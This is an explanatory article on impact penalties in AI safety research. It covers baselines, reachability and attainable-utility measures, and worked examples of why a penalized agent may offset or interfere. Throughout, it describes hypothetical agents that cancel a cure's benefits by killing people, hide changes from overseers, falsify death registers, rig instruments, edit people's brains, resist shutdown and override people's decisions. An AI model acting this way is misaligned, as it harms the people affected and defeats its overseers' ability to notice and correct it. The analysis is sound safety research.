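# Offsetting: why an AI agent penalized for its impact may cancel the results of what it was asked to do

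## What is an impact penalty, and what does it compare the world with?

An impact penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's reward, in proportion to how far the agent has moved the world from some comparison state. AI safety researchers developed such penalties mainly between 2015 and 2020, hoping that a penalized agent would do its task and little else. A problem arises when the task itself is a large change. An agent that has cured a disease, for example, may be able to lower its penalty by cancelling the effects of the cure, which researchers call offsetting. Whether the agent gains by this depends on the comparison state, how the designer measures distance from it, and how the designer rewards the task.

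The agents discussed here are reinforcement learning agents. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a number, its reward. By trial and error, or by planning with a model of the world, it finds a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible over the whole run, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. If the reward function has no term for some part of the world, the agent will change that part whenever doing so raises its total reward even slightly.

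*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example of a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase of water in its path. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can be confident of foreseeing and penalizing every such accident. *Measuring side effects* (Krakovna, 2019) defines side effects as disruptions that the objective does not require. By this definition, the broken vase is a side effect of moving the box, but broken eggs are not a side effect of making an omelette.

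Amodei and colleagues saw reasons to address side effects in general rather than task by task. Many of the things an agent should leave alone are the same across tasks. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. An arbitrary disturbance is also more likely to be bad than good, since the existing state of a place may already reflect what people want. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, make a similar argument by splitting the reward into a task part and an environment part. Designers can usually anticipate what matters for the task because they are thinking about it. The environment part has to cover everything else that could happen, and a penalty on change is a rough substitute for it.

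### The formula

At every step the agent receives:

total reward = task reward − λ × deviation from the baseline

The task reward is the reward the designer assigns for doing the task. The baseline is the state that the actual state is compared with. The deviation measure is the rule that turns the difference between the two into a number. The penalty weight λ, which some papers write as β or μ, is the amount subtracted from the task reward for each unit of deviation.

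Suppose the penalty weight λ is 2, and that breaking a vase and breaking some eggs each produce a one-off deviation of 1. A robot would gain half a unit of reward by taking a shortcut through the vase but incur a penalty of two, so it goes around. An omelette that earns ten units of reward is still worth making after the two-unit penalty for breaking the eggs. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses these two cases to argue for a penalty rather than a prohibition, because a rule against ever making the starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette however much anyone wanted it. The argument depends on a sensible λ, since the agent will do nothing if λ is too high and break the vase if it is too low.

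In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015, usually cited as 2017) wrote the early form as U = u − μR, where u is the agent's goal and R is the penalty. They had very powerful systems in mind. The goal "cure this person's cancer" is compatible with killing her and destroying all her cells. A designer who adds a clause against killing must then add clauses about imprisonment, lost happiness and lost liberty, and the list grows with the power of the system. They proposed limiting the system's effect on the world as a whole. They also wanted u to have a maximum that the agent could easily approach, and R to have no maximum, so that no success at the task could outweigh the penalty for unlimited impact.

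Armstrong and Levinstein compared the world with one in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagined the start signal travelling along a wire through an unstable gas, with a tiny chance that the gas blocks it. They then compared how likely various facts are if the signal gets through with how likely they are if it doesn't. These facts included the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and they thought millions or billions of such variables would be needed. In one version, the penalty R is the largest gap between the two sets of probabilities. They used probabilities so that the agent would not be penalized for differences no one could have predicted, since every act rearranges atoms and, through chaotic processes, may change the weather or the result of a close election.

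*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps this structure, subtracting λ times a deviation from a default action, but adjusts λ while the agent runs and accepts scores from almost any source, including smaller models. For agents built on language models, however, *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) reports that researchers have mostly studied unwanted changes at evaluation time. It also describes guards that block risky actions as the agent works. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) lists the earlier side-effect penalties among the precedents for a scheme that classifies an agent's tool calls by reversibility. A label fixed in advance involves no comparison with a world in which the agent stayed idle, so it avoids the problem of choosing a baseline that penalties of the older form face.

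### Three comparison worlds

At noon, someone asks a household robot to move a box from the hall into an open kitchen cupboard. A person at the kitchen table is starting to eat a sandwich. By ten past twelve, the box is in the cupboard, the person has eaten half the sandwich, and the robot's latest step was to shut the cupboard door.

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began, which here is the kitchen at noon. The initial inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the start. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

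| Baseline | Comparison kitchen | What differs from the actual kitchen at 12:10 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Whole sandwich, box in the hall, cupboard open, clock at noon | Sandwich, box, cupboard door, clock |
| Initial inaction | Half a sandwich, box in the hall, cupboard open, clock at 12:10 | Box, cupboard door |
| Stepwise inaction | Half a sandwich, box in the cupboard, cupboard open, clock at 12:10 | Cupboard door |

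The starting-state baseline can penalize the robot even for the movement of the clock's hands, as Turner and colleagues pointed out. The initial inaction baseline penalizes the robot for as long as the box stays in the cupboard, which gives it some reason to offset the move by carrying the box back to the hall after collecting its reward. The stepwise baseline penalizes each movement of the box only at the step when the robot makes it. Designers usually combine this baseline with inaction rollouts, which predict what follows from a given state if the agent does nothing further, so that delayed effects also count.

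Turner and colleagues interpret each baseline as an assumption about how the world came to suit people. For the starting state baseline, the assumption is that the world was already well arranged at the start. For the initial inaction baseline, it is that processes already under way at the start, such as the person's lunch, serve people well. Comparing one step at a time allows for people who keep adjusting things in response to what the agent does.

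Both inaction baselines need a definition of doing nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein meant that the system is never turned on. Later experimenters mostly use a "no-op", an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Lindner and colleagues note that the two definitions differ slightly, because an agent's presence alone can influence its surroundings. Stopping can also have effects, as in Amodei and colleagues' example of a robot that suddenly stops acting while carrying a heavy box. The no-deployment definition is still used outside impact penalties too. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) draw the line between beneficial and detrimental performance at the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent.

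An inaction baseline describes what happens by default, which may be good or bad. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), explained that its role is to filter out effects the agent did not cause. For example, if someone dies while the agent is not deployed, the death does not count as part of the agent's impact.

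### Interference

The starting-state baseline counts every change since the start, whoever or whatever caused it. In the kitchen, when the person at the table eats the sandwich, the robot is penalized as though it had eaten the sandwich itself. If the robot takes the sandwich away and keeps it whole, the world stays closer to its noon state and the robot's total reward is higher. An agent that stops changes that people or natural processes would bring about is said to interfere. Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016 that an agent penalized for distance from the starting state would resist every source of change, natural or human.

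Comparing the world with one where the robot does nothing was meant to remove this incentive. The person eats the sandwich in that world too, so the missing sandwich doesn't count as a difference, and the robot gains nothing by saving it.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a formal test. The test sets the task reward to zero, so that only the side-effect term remains. If some policy then scores higher than a default policy such as doing nothing, there is an interference incentive, because the agent has a reason unrelated to its task to depart from the default.

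The 2018 paper includes a small simulated world for observing the behaviour. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and the agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it pushes the dish off the belt on the way. An agent with no penalty has no reason to touch the dish. With a starting-state baseline, some agents pushed it off, depending on the deviation measure used.

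### Measuring the deviation

A measure that only added up physical differences would be useless. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, retell an argument about an AI whose actions tip the Earth very slightly off balance, enough to shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. The main proposals instead measure the agent's options, by comparing what it could still bring about from the actual state with what it could have brought about from the baseline.

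Unreachability is the simplest of them. Write s for the actual state and b for the baseline:

deviation = 1 − R(s; b)

R(s; b) is the reachability of b from s. When outcomes are certain, it equals γ^N, where N is the number of steps on the quickest route and γ is a discount factor no greater than 1. With γ at 0.9 and the baseline three steps away, reachability is about 0.73 and the deviation 0.27. If the agent cannot get back, the deviation is 1, its maximum. Krakovna and colleagues objected in 2018 that an agent therefore gets the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. The sushi world shows a related defect. The starting state there can never be reached again, so an unreachability penalty with the starting-state baseline stays at its maximum whatever the agent does. The agent with this penalty left the sushi alone, though *designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*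 says this was arguably for the wrong reason, while agents with the two finer measures interfered.

One of these is relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced in the first version of their 2018 paper. It runs over every possible state x and averages the loss of access:

deviation = average over x of max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Suppose a room contains three vases, each whole or broken, so there are eight possible arrangements. This example ignores everything else, including the time it takes to get from one arrangement to another. From the untouched room, the agent can reach all eight. Once it has broken one vase, it can reach four, and the deviation is 0.5. Once it has broken all three, it can reach only one, and the deviation is 0.875. Unreachability would be 1 in both cases. Relative reachability rises with the damage, but the third vase adds far less than the first.

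Attainable utility, from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, and the measure is the average change in how well the agent could do on each of them:

deviation = average over r of |V_r(b) − V_r(s)|

Here V_r is the most reward of type r that the agent could collect from a given state. The auxiliary functions need not resemble the real task. Turner and colleagues drew them at random, and five were enough to produce cautious behaviour in their small grid worlds. They reasoned that goals overlap, so a broken vase hinders every goal that involves vases, quite possibly including one that the designer forgot to write down. Like the reachability measures, this one concerns what the agent itself could achieve. Turner remarked in a comment under Vika's 2020 post that a vase broken on the other side of the planet would never affect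 this measure.

The vertical bars in the formula mean that attainable utility penalizes change in either direction, whereas relative reachability penalizes only lost options. Designers can make this choice separately from the choice of measure, since either measure can easily be written to penalize only losses or any change. Turner and colleagues chose any change because a loss-only penalty would not penalize an agent for avoiding shutdown. If people will switch the agent off unless it acts, avoiding shutdown raises its ability to achieve nearly every auxiliary goal compared with the baseline, in which it is off and can achieve nothing.

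Later papers have not settled the matter. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise inaction baseline but penalizes only negative effects. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli noted that the field had no agreed account of what problem these penalties solve, and derived one. Their agent works on a provisional goal and has a probability p, at each step, of learning the true one. It does best by maximizing expected reward minus p/(1 − p) times the shortfall in what it could attain on the possible true goals, compared with following a default policy from the start. The weight p/(1 − p) is 1/9 when p is 0.1 and 1 when p is 0.5. The shortfall can be negative, so an agent that ends up with more options than the default policy would have left it receives a bonus. Turner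 and colleagues cautioned that an agent sharing its environment with people might then prevent them from correcting it.

If an agent is asked to cure a disease, an any-change measure can penalize it for the recoveries themselves, while a loss-only measure penalizes it only for what the recoveries make impossible.

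## Why would an agent cure a disease and then cancel the benefits?

A cure for cancer lowers the number of people who die each year. The initial inaction baseline compares the actual world with one in which the agent never produced the cure and cancer kept killing people. If the deviation measure counts a fall in deaths as well as a rise, the agent is penalized every year for the lives the cure saves. It can avoid further penalties by ensuring that as many people die as would have died without the cure.

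Eliezer Yudkowsky described this case in *Low impact*, an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment. He measured impact as the expected distance from the outcome of doing nothing. An AI told to cure cancer with the least impact might include the worldwide death rate in its model and take "offsetting actions" to keep annual deaths constant. Later in the article, he described the AI killing a corresponding number of people. "Constant" is slightly imprecise, because the comparison is with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. If deaths were going to rise as the population aged, the AI would have to make them rise by the same amount.

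Such an agent's goal doesn't favour death. If its task had cost lives, the same impact penalty would have led it to save some.

Lindner and colleagues attributed the problem to what designers leave out of the task reward. A designer usually rewards a state that signals completion, such as a cure that has passed its trials. People want the task done because of its consequences, but except in the simplest tasks, nobody can assign a reward to each one. The agent earns nothing for the consequences the designer left out, including the cure's main benefit, but it is still penalized for them.

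### Undoing, cancelling and hiding

Yudkowsky's other example is an AI told to paint every car pink. People noticing the pink cars would also be a change in the world, so the AI has a reason to obscure their vision. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) mentions subtly changing people's brains as another way to get the same result. In an example from *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), an AI builds a house for its operator. Living there would affect the operator's career and the local economy for years, so the AI may get a lower impact score by building the house and then keeping the operator out. Taylor and colleagues expected the problem to become especially serious with large goals such as curing cancer.

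These examples involve different behaviours, and a remedy for one may not work for another. In the simplest, the agent undoes the change it was asked to make. It collects its reward for curing cancer, then destroys the formula and the remaining stocks, and cancer returns. Most experiments study this kind of behaviour, such as an agent rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back.

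An agent can instead leave the requested change in place and cancel its downstream effects. For example, cancer remains curable but the death rate does not change, or the house remains standing but nobody lives in it. Someone who checked only whether the agent had done its task would find nothing wrong, because the patients' tumours are gone.

In the pink car example, the agent hides the change. Hiding is a special case of cancelling, since being noticed is itself a downstream effect, but many other effects depend on it. An owner who never learns that the car is pink doesn't complain to the police, sue anyone or pay for a respray. By keeping people from learning about a change, the agent can prevent a long chain of consequences at once. It also keeps the people most likely to correct it from doing so, because they can't object to a change they haven't noticed.

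### How the idea developed

The worry is older than the Arbital article. In an early post, *the mathematics of reduced impact help needed*, Stuart Armstrong proposed comparing worlds by a large set of coarse measurements. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that the AI would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel the accidental effects of its existence and force the world back towards the path those measurements would otherwise have followed. He added that giving some measurements more weight than others would not help.

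The Arbital article is undated, but *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, a post announcing the republication of the site's articles, dates them to between about 2015 and 2017. Yudkowsky (2015) discussed a low-impact AI in *Safe impact measure* by December 2015. His list of open problems, first posted in March 2016 and revised that April, warns about "offsetting actions that cancel out the good effects" of what users were trying to do, so the idea had its present name by the spring of 2016.

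In September 2018, Alex Turner listed "no offsetting" among the requirements for an impact measure. The measure should not give an agent an incentive to artificially reduce its impact by making the world more like it was, or more like it would have been. Turner distinguished ex post offsetting, in which the agent acts first and cancels the effects afterwards, from ex ante offsetting, in which it arranges the cancellation beforehand. For example, the agent might build a machine that, at the press of a single button, rescues the vase and then puts it back.

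Some people had proposed an ex ante version of the cancer example, in which the agent gives a patient a cure that also kills the patient when the cancer would have. Turner was unsure whether to count it, because the downstream effects of an action did not seem cleanly separable. Banning all such arrangements also looked too strict. An agent that builds a self-driving car to take someone to work sets later events in motion too, and it could hardly build the car if it had to answer for each of the car's movements separately from the rest of the plan. But allowing them all would bring back the harms of ex post offsetting, since the agent would only need to arrange them in advance. Turner later stopped endorsing the list as a way to grade impact measures, but researchers kept the term.

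### A worked example

Suppose an agent earns a one-time reward of 100 units when it delivers a cure. For the next ten years, fewer people die than in the comparison world, and the agent loses 5 units a year for this, or 50 in all. As soon as it has its reward, the agent could take a single action that brings the number of deaths back to the comparison world's level. That action would disturb other things the penalty covers, such as road traffic or the stock of some chemical, and the agent would lose 10 units once for this. Nothing else affects the score.

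| What the agent does | Score at the original λ | Score with λ tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Cures the disease | 100 − 50 = 50 | 100 − 150 = −50 |
| Cures the disease and cancels the fall in deaths | 100 − 10 = 90 | 100 − 30 = 70 |

At the original weight, the agent scores 40 units higher if it cancels the benefit. A designer who thought the agent was having too much impact might triple λ. Curing the disease alone would then score worse than doing nothing, but curing it and cancelling the benefit would still score well. Under the heavier penalty, the agent would cure the disease only if it could also cancel the fall in deaths.

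Adjusting λ can change how much the agent does, but it can't make the agent prefer the plain cure. If the designer multiplies the original weight by k, curing alone scores 100 − 50k, and curing and cancelling scores 100 − 10k, which is higher for every k above zero. With k below 2, an agent that couldn't cancel would still provide the cure. Between 2 and 10, only an agent that can cancel will provide it. Above 10, the agent does nothing.

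### The conditions for offsetting

In the example, the agent gets its reward on delivery and keeps it whatever happens next. This matters most for whether the agent would undo the cure itself. If the designer instead gave 10 units of reward a year for as long as the cure worked, an agent that destroyed the cure would lose the remaining reward. An agent that kept the cure but cancelled the fall in deaths would lose nothing, and over ten years it would still score 90. Cancelling the downstream effect requires only that the task reward not depend on it.

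The penalty continues after the reward ends. The initial inaction baseline compares the actual world each year with the one in which the agent never acted, so the agent can avoid all future penalties by cancelling the cure's effect. If it received the full penalty of 50 when it delivered the cure, and none afterwards, it would have no reason to raise the death rate later.

The agent's gain from canceling therefore depends on how many years of penalties remain. An agent that discovers a way to cancel only after seven years still gains, because it gives up 10 to avoid three yearly penalties of 5. With two years left, it breaks even. Discounting also weakens the incentive. If the agent gives each year's penalty 90% of the weight of the year before, the ten penalties total about 33 at the outset, and giving up 10 to avoid them is still worthwhile. If it gives each year half the weight of the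 year before, they total just under 10, so the agent leaves the death rate alone.

Ex post offsetting also requires the agent to be able to act after it has earned its reward, so switching it off when it delivers the cure would prevent it. But the agent could still design a cure that later kills patients without any further action. The agent's original reason for making the change doesn't matter. If the designer added a penalty after the agent had acted, and the penalty measured impact from the beginning, the agent would have the same reason to reverse what it had done, whatever harm the reversal caused.

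Finally, the cancelling action must incur only a small penalty for its effects on the variables that the penalty covers. Killing as many people as the cure saves is a catastrophe in human terms, but in the example it adds only 10 to the penalty, all of it for traffic and chemicals. The killings themselves add nothing, because they return total deaths to the level in the comparison world.

### How coarse variables make cancelling cheap

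Total deaths is a coarse variable that stays the same whether a cancer patient or a healthy stranger dies, so the agent can trade one death for the other. A variable that distinguished between the two deaths would prevent this trade.

Suppose that the cure saves 1,000 people a year and that the penalty depends on the names of the people who died. Each name that appears in the records of one world but not the other adds 0.005 units to the penalty, so the cure alone still adds 5 a year. (The example ignores the later deaths of the people who survive.) If the agent also kills 1,000 strangers a year, the patients' names are still missing from the records and the strangers' names are added, so 2,000 names differ and the yearly penalty rises to 10. Over ten years, the penalty is 100 for the names and 10 for the disturbance, which lowers the agent's score to −10. Curing the disease and leaving people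 alone still scores 50, so it is now the better choice.

A cure that kills each patient on the day the cancer would have killed them still leaves the list of names the same as if there had been no cure. If the agent can make such a cure for the same 10 units, its score returns to 90. The designer can add the cause of death to the list of variables, then the patient's symptoms in the preceding months, then what the doctors told the family. Each addition makes a convincing substitute harder to produce, but doesn't make the agent value the patient's survival.

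Armstrong made the general case for adding variables in *the mathematics of reduced impact help needed*. He imagined an AI that gains from each paperclip it makes, up to a thousand. To measure its impact, he suggested an enormous set of statistics, similar to the variables in his paper with Levinstein, from every country's GDP to the number of funny cat pictures that people view each minute. He conceded that an AI could in theory take over the cosmos while keeping all these numbers steady. More plausibly, it could rig the instruments that report the numbers to it so that the readings stayed steady. In the cancer example, the AI would falsify the death register, which might be much easier than killing anyone and is a form of hiding. Armstrong hoped that, with enough statistics and enough different ways of estimating each one, the AI would decide that a thousand paperclips were not worth the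 risk of trying.

That hope depends on the limited reward. One reply to Yudkowsky's objection in the comments was that an agent which can always do nothing will never accept a penalty larger than its reward, so massive nanotechnology is no threat if it reliably registers as a very large impact. Another reply was to penalize the largest single gap in any statistic at any moment, instead of an average. Averaging lets an agent make up for one conspicuous disturbance by smoothing out many small ones. Both are reasonable answers to the nanotechnology, but they help less with the death rate, because the fall in deaths may itself be the largest gap and the agent may be able to cancel it by small means.

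Finer variables also make the penalty harder to set, because in a chaotic world almost any action changes a great many details. Lindner and colleagues point out that a penalty on all of them either would stop the agent from acting or, at a lower λ, might be too weak to prevent real harm. Armstrong and Levinstein advised against overly fine descriptions for this sort of reason, but coarser descriptions give the agent more room to exchange one death for another. Lindner and colleagues also note that an advanced system may do better by changing its own description of the world, and the designer would then have no control over how fine it was.

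### Why better prediction gives the agent more to cancel

When an agent calculates the penalty from its own predictions, it has no reason to cancel an effect it does not foresee. An agent with a crude model of medicine might predict only that tumours will shrink. With a better model, it would also predict fewer deaths. With a still better one, it could predict that hospitals will lose income and that a larger population will use more resources. Arbital includes both among the acceptable results of curing cancer. Each predicted effect is another difference from the comparison world, and the agent gains by removing it whenever doing so would lower its score less than leaving it alone.

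Yudkowsky gave an extreme example of this in the comments on Armstrong's post. Someone asks a question of an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. The answer "yes" makes the person sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The oracle foresees this, breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in a way that resembles a hurricane as closely as possible.

Another commenter thought the example failed because hurricanes depend on a vast number of unpredictable events. A sneeze would barely change the oracle's estimate of the chance of a hurricane, so it would add almost nothing to a penalty based on the oracle's beliefs. This is a good answer to the hurricane example, but it doesn't cover effects that an able predictor could foresee. In Yudkowsky's next example, the oracle's answer predictably leads a researcher to break up with a partner, and the oracle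 goes to any lengths to reunite the couple. The cancer case is similar, because a cure for a disease predictably leads to fewer deaths from it.

A more capable agent also has more ways to cancel the effects it foresees. On Arbital, Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that becomes able to edit people's brains so that they don't notice its changes. In another of his examples, an AI's task is part of a plan to protect the world from hostile AI. If the plan works, it lowers the probability of catastrophe, which an impact measure can track. To restore the old probability, the AI might set up devices that create hostile AIs at random.

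Tests on a weaker version may therefore give false reassurance. An agent that has never cancelled the effects of its work may have been unable to predict them or to do anything about them, and it could gain either ability after testing ends. Lindner and colleagues observe that keeping the agent's predictions poor is not an attractive solution, because an agent needs to predict the consequences of its actions to avoid side effects at all. An agent that can't predict that its cure will lower the death rate may also fail to predict that the cure will damage the liver.

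## Does the initial inaction baseline stop the agent interfering with people?

It does until the agent changes something that people respond to. With this baseline, the household robot has no reason to save the sandwich. But suppose an agent cures a sixty-year-old woman of cancer, and she puts off her retirement, moves closer to her daughter and votes in the next election. None of this happens in the comparison world, where she has died. If the penalty covers such things, each of her choices adds to it, and the agent can lower it by preventing them.

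Stopping her from moving house would be offsetting, since she could not have moved without the cure. It would also be interference, since moving was her decision. The baseline only separates what would have happened anyway from what would not, so her move counts as the agent's impact, just as a river poisoned by the agent would.

People who were never ill change their behavior too. Workers who expect longer lives save more, governments raise the pension age, and medical students choose other specialties. These decisions build on one another, so the actual world becomes less and less like the comparison world. Krakovna criticized the initial inaction baseline for this reason in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. She said that if an agent acts continuously, the world in which it did nothing becomes "more and more different" from the actual one, and she doubted that it was still a relevant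 comparison.

Late reversals also do more harm than early ones. Naiff and Goel point out that people may by then have made decisions that rely on the change. If an agent withdrew a cancer cure after a week, doctors could go back to the old treatments, but after twenty years the hospitals might have no cancer wards left.

### Stasis incentives

Arbital uses the term "stasis incentives" for an agent's reasons to keep the world as it would otherwise have been. In one example, an AI edits its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if it had received its task and then done nothing. Programmers whose AI did nothing would probably look for a fault, so the edited programmers might keep trying to repair a working AI even though they already have the cure.

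Armstrong and Levinstein noticed that if their start signal failed, people would probably try to turn the AI on again. If the second attempt succeeded, the comparison world would contain a cure too, so the agent would have less to cancel, but the penalty would also restrain it less. Arbital describes two AIs, each of which would take over a whole task if the other did nothing. Each therefore calculates that its own actions make almost no difference, so together they can change the world a great deal with almost no penalty.

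Other examples on Arbital concern things rather than people. In one, an AI spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to the state it would have been in if the AI had done nothing. In another, an AI paints cars with nanomachines that quietly build a weather-control system, so that its next task will not disturb the weather.

These examples assume an extraordinarily powerful AI, but an agent needs much less power to interfere with responses to its work, for example by delaying publication or misleading a regulator. Armstrong and Levinstein worried that news of an AI's actions might alone affect economic policy, philosophy and the future development of AI. An agent that could predict this might find that every action had a large impact, whatever the penalty weight. They suggested sealing the AI in a box so that people could not see whether it was running.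 That would prevent responses to the AI's existence, but people have to learn about a cure to use it.

### The formal definition

Krakovna and colleagues wrote their 2020 test for interference as a formula. Their side-effect term is an auxiliary reward for being able to complete tasks that someone might set later in the same environment. With the task reward at zero, the value of a policy is:

W_π(s₀) = expected sum over k of γ^k × r_aux(s_k)

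Here π is a policy, s₀ is the starting state, s_k is the state after k steps, r_aux is the auxiliary reward and γ is a discount factor below 1. Let π′ be the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. There is an interference incentive if W_π(s₀) exceeds W_π′(s₀) for some policy π.

The simplest auxiliary reward fails this test, as a two-state example in the paper shows. In the kitchen version of that example, the sandwich is either whole or eaten. Two future tasks are equally likely, one needing a whole sandwich and the other an empty plate. A task gives a reward of 1 if the robot can complete it at once, 0.9 if it needs one step, and 0 if it is impossible. Once the person has eaten the sandwich, only the empty-plate task is possible, so the average reward is 0.5. If the robot keeps the sandwich whole, it can complete the first task at once and the second after one step, by giving the sandwich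 back. The average is then 0.95, so the robot gets a higher auxiliary reward by taking the sandwich from the person.

Krakovna and colleagues removed this incentive by adding an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy for the same number of steps. A future task now gives a reward only when both agents have completed it, so whichever finishes first waits for the other. The sandwich is gone for the reference agent, so the whole-sandwich task gives no reward. If the robot has kept the sandwich, the empty-plate task gives a reward of 0.9, because the robot still needs one step to complete it.

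| Average auxiliary reward | Person eats the sandwich | Robot keeps it whole |
|---|---|---|
| Without the reference agent | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| With the reference agent | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The paper's Proposition 2 generalizes this result to any deterministic environment, where each action has only one possible outcome. In such an environment, W_π(s₀) is never greater than W_π′(s₀), so the agent has no interference incentive.

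To prove this, suppose the agent needs N steps to complete a future task and the reference agent needs N′. The reward for the task is γ^max(N, N′), because the faster agent waits for the slower one. The maximum is at least N′, and the reward shrinks as the number of steps grows, so the reward is at most γ^N′. An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so it receives exactly γ^N′. It therefore does at least as well as any other agent on every task at every step, and so in total.

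### After the agent has acted

The proposition applies to an agent that has no task and is still at the start. Once an agent has changed the world, its state differs from the reference agent's, and doing nothing may no longer be its best policy.

Suppose an agent has delivered its cure and collected all its task reward. A hospital now plans to turn its cancer ward into a maternity unit. A future task that needs a cancer ward takes one step if the ward exists and five if someone must rebuild it first. The reference agent, in a world without the cure, still has the ward. With γ at 0.9, the discounted reward for that task is 0.9 if the agent stops the conversion and 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, if it lets the hospital go ahead.

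The new maternity unit does not make up for this. A task that needs a maternity unit takes the reference agent five steps, because it would have to convert its own ward. The agent has to wait for the reference agent, so the task is worth 0.59 whether or not the hospital builds the unit.

The agent in this example has no task reward left to earn, as the definition requires, yet it gains by interfering because the test now begins after the cure. The auxiliary reward can never exceed what the reference agent's options allow, so at the start the agent has no reason to depart from the baseline. Once the agent has fallen below that limit, the same rule gives it a reason to restore whatever options still exist in the comparison world, including those that people have chosen to give up.

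The future-task reward counts only lost options. Under a measure that penalizes any change, the maternity unit would itself add to the penalty, and the agent would have a second reason to stop the hospital.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised a different objection in the interview. The definition specifies which policy should be best when there is no task, but not how to rank the others. Once there is a task, the agent must choose among those others. Two policies might both reach the goal, one of them by interfering with someone's lunch, and the definition does not require that policy to score lower. Krakovna agreed that this mattered and did not regard the definition as final. In a note to the interview, she also warned that an agent with an interference incentive might try to take control of its surroundings to keep them stable.

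### Chance events

Doing nothing leads to one history in a deterministic environment, but it can lead to many when there are chance events. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent standing still in a room when a visitor comes in and, 10% of the time, knocks over a vase. The agent should not stop the visitor in those cases, and it should not break the vase itself in the other 90%.

Averaging over the possible histories gives the agent an unwanted incentive to interfere with the visitor. Suppose a future task gives a reward of 1 if the vase is intact in both the agent's world and the reference agent's, and 0 otherwise. If chance events in the two worlds are independent and the agent does nothing, both vases survive with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the agent guards its own vase from the visitor, only the reference agent's vase is at risk, and the probability rises to 0.9.

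The paper's remedy is to use the same chance events in both worlds. A simulator generates its chance events from a starting number, the random seed, so if both worlds share a seed, the visitor knocks over the vase in both or in neither. The average reward is then 0.9 for either doing nothing or guarding the vase, and 0 for breaking it. Under the refined definition, there is no interference incentive if the baseline policy is best for every seed. But outside a simulator, nobody can rerun an afternoon with the same chance events and an idle agent, and Krakovna and colleagues did not know how to apply the idea there.

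### Chaotic systems

The weather makes the problem worse because the agent's own movements affect it. Weather is chaotic, so a tiny disturbance can grow until the whole state is different. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger, which might change the weather and so delay a conception by seconds, giving the parents a different child. An agent that has moved at all cannot expect the weather a year later, or eventually the population, to match the comparison world's.

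Lindner and colleagues note that the stepwise inaction baseline has the same problem. They distinguish typical actions, which an agent needs for many tasks, from atypical ones. If the environment is very sensitive to a typical action, such as moving around, a strong penalty will stop the agent from working. Sensitivity to an atypical action, such as firing a weapon, matters less because the agent seldom needs to take that action.

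Arbital describes an opposite failure, "chaotic permissiveness". If every action moves all the air in the atmosphere, the agent may already face the maximum penalty for disturbing the weather. It would then face no further penalty for steering the air, even into a hurricane. As with offsetting, tests on a weaker agent might not reveal the problem.

Lindner and colleagues suggested comparing probabilities instead of single histories, an idea they took from Armstrong and Levinstein. The penalty depends on how much two distributions differ: p(s | A), the probability of a state s at some later time given the agent's actions, and p(s | B), its probability given the baseline's. Both average over all disturbances that do not come from the agent. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no concrete impact penalty that worked this way.

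Suppose a coastal city has a 2% chance of a hurricane in a given week next year. Like the sneeze in Yudkowsky's oracle example, the agent's ordinary movements barely change that estimate. If the agent deliberately steers a storm towards the city, the chance might rise to 60%, and the penalty would reflect that increase.

Arbital questions penalties that count only foreseeable effects, because they might let an agent release a poison as long as it did not know who would be hurt. Including a variable for the total number of poisonings would deal with this case, since the agent could predict the total without knowing the victims. On AXRP, Krakovna suggested another safeguard, requiring actions that people can understand. An agent might serve a voter apricots instead of the biscuits they wanted, because it has calculated that this will change their vote. If people asked why it chose apricots,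 it would have no ordinary reason to give.

Comparing probabilities also removes the incentive to guard the vase. If the agent does nothing, the vase has a 10% chance of breaking, as in the baseline. Guarding it lowers the chance to zero, which adds to the penalty. However, the agent could keep the visitor away and break the vase itself one time in ten. The chance would still be 10%, so the penalty would not discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues wanted a comparison with one specific history, which would rule this out, but in a chaotic world no agent that acts can match a specific history.

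The change to probabilities doesn't protect people's responses to a cure either. An agent may not be able to predict where one recovered patient will move, but it can predict that thousands of patients will retire later, buy houses and vote. The agent still gains by cancelling these effects because they change the probabilities.

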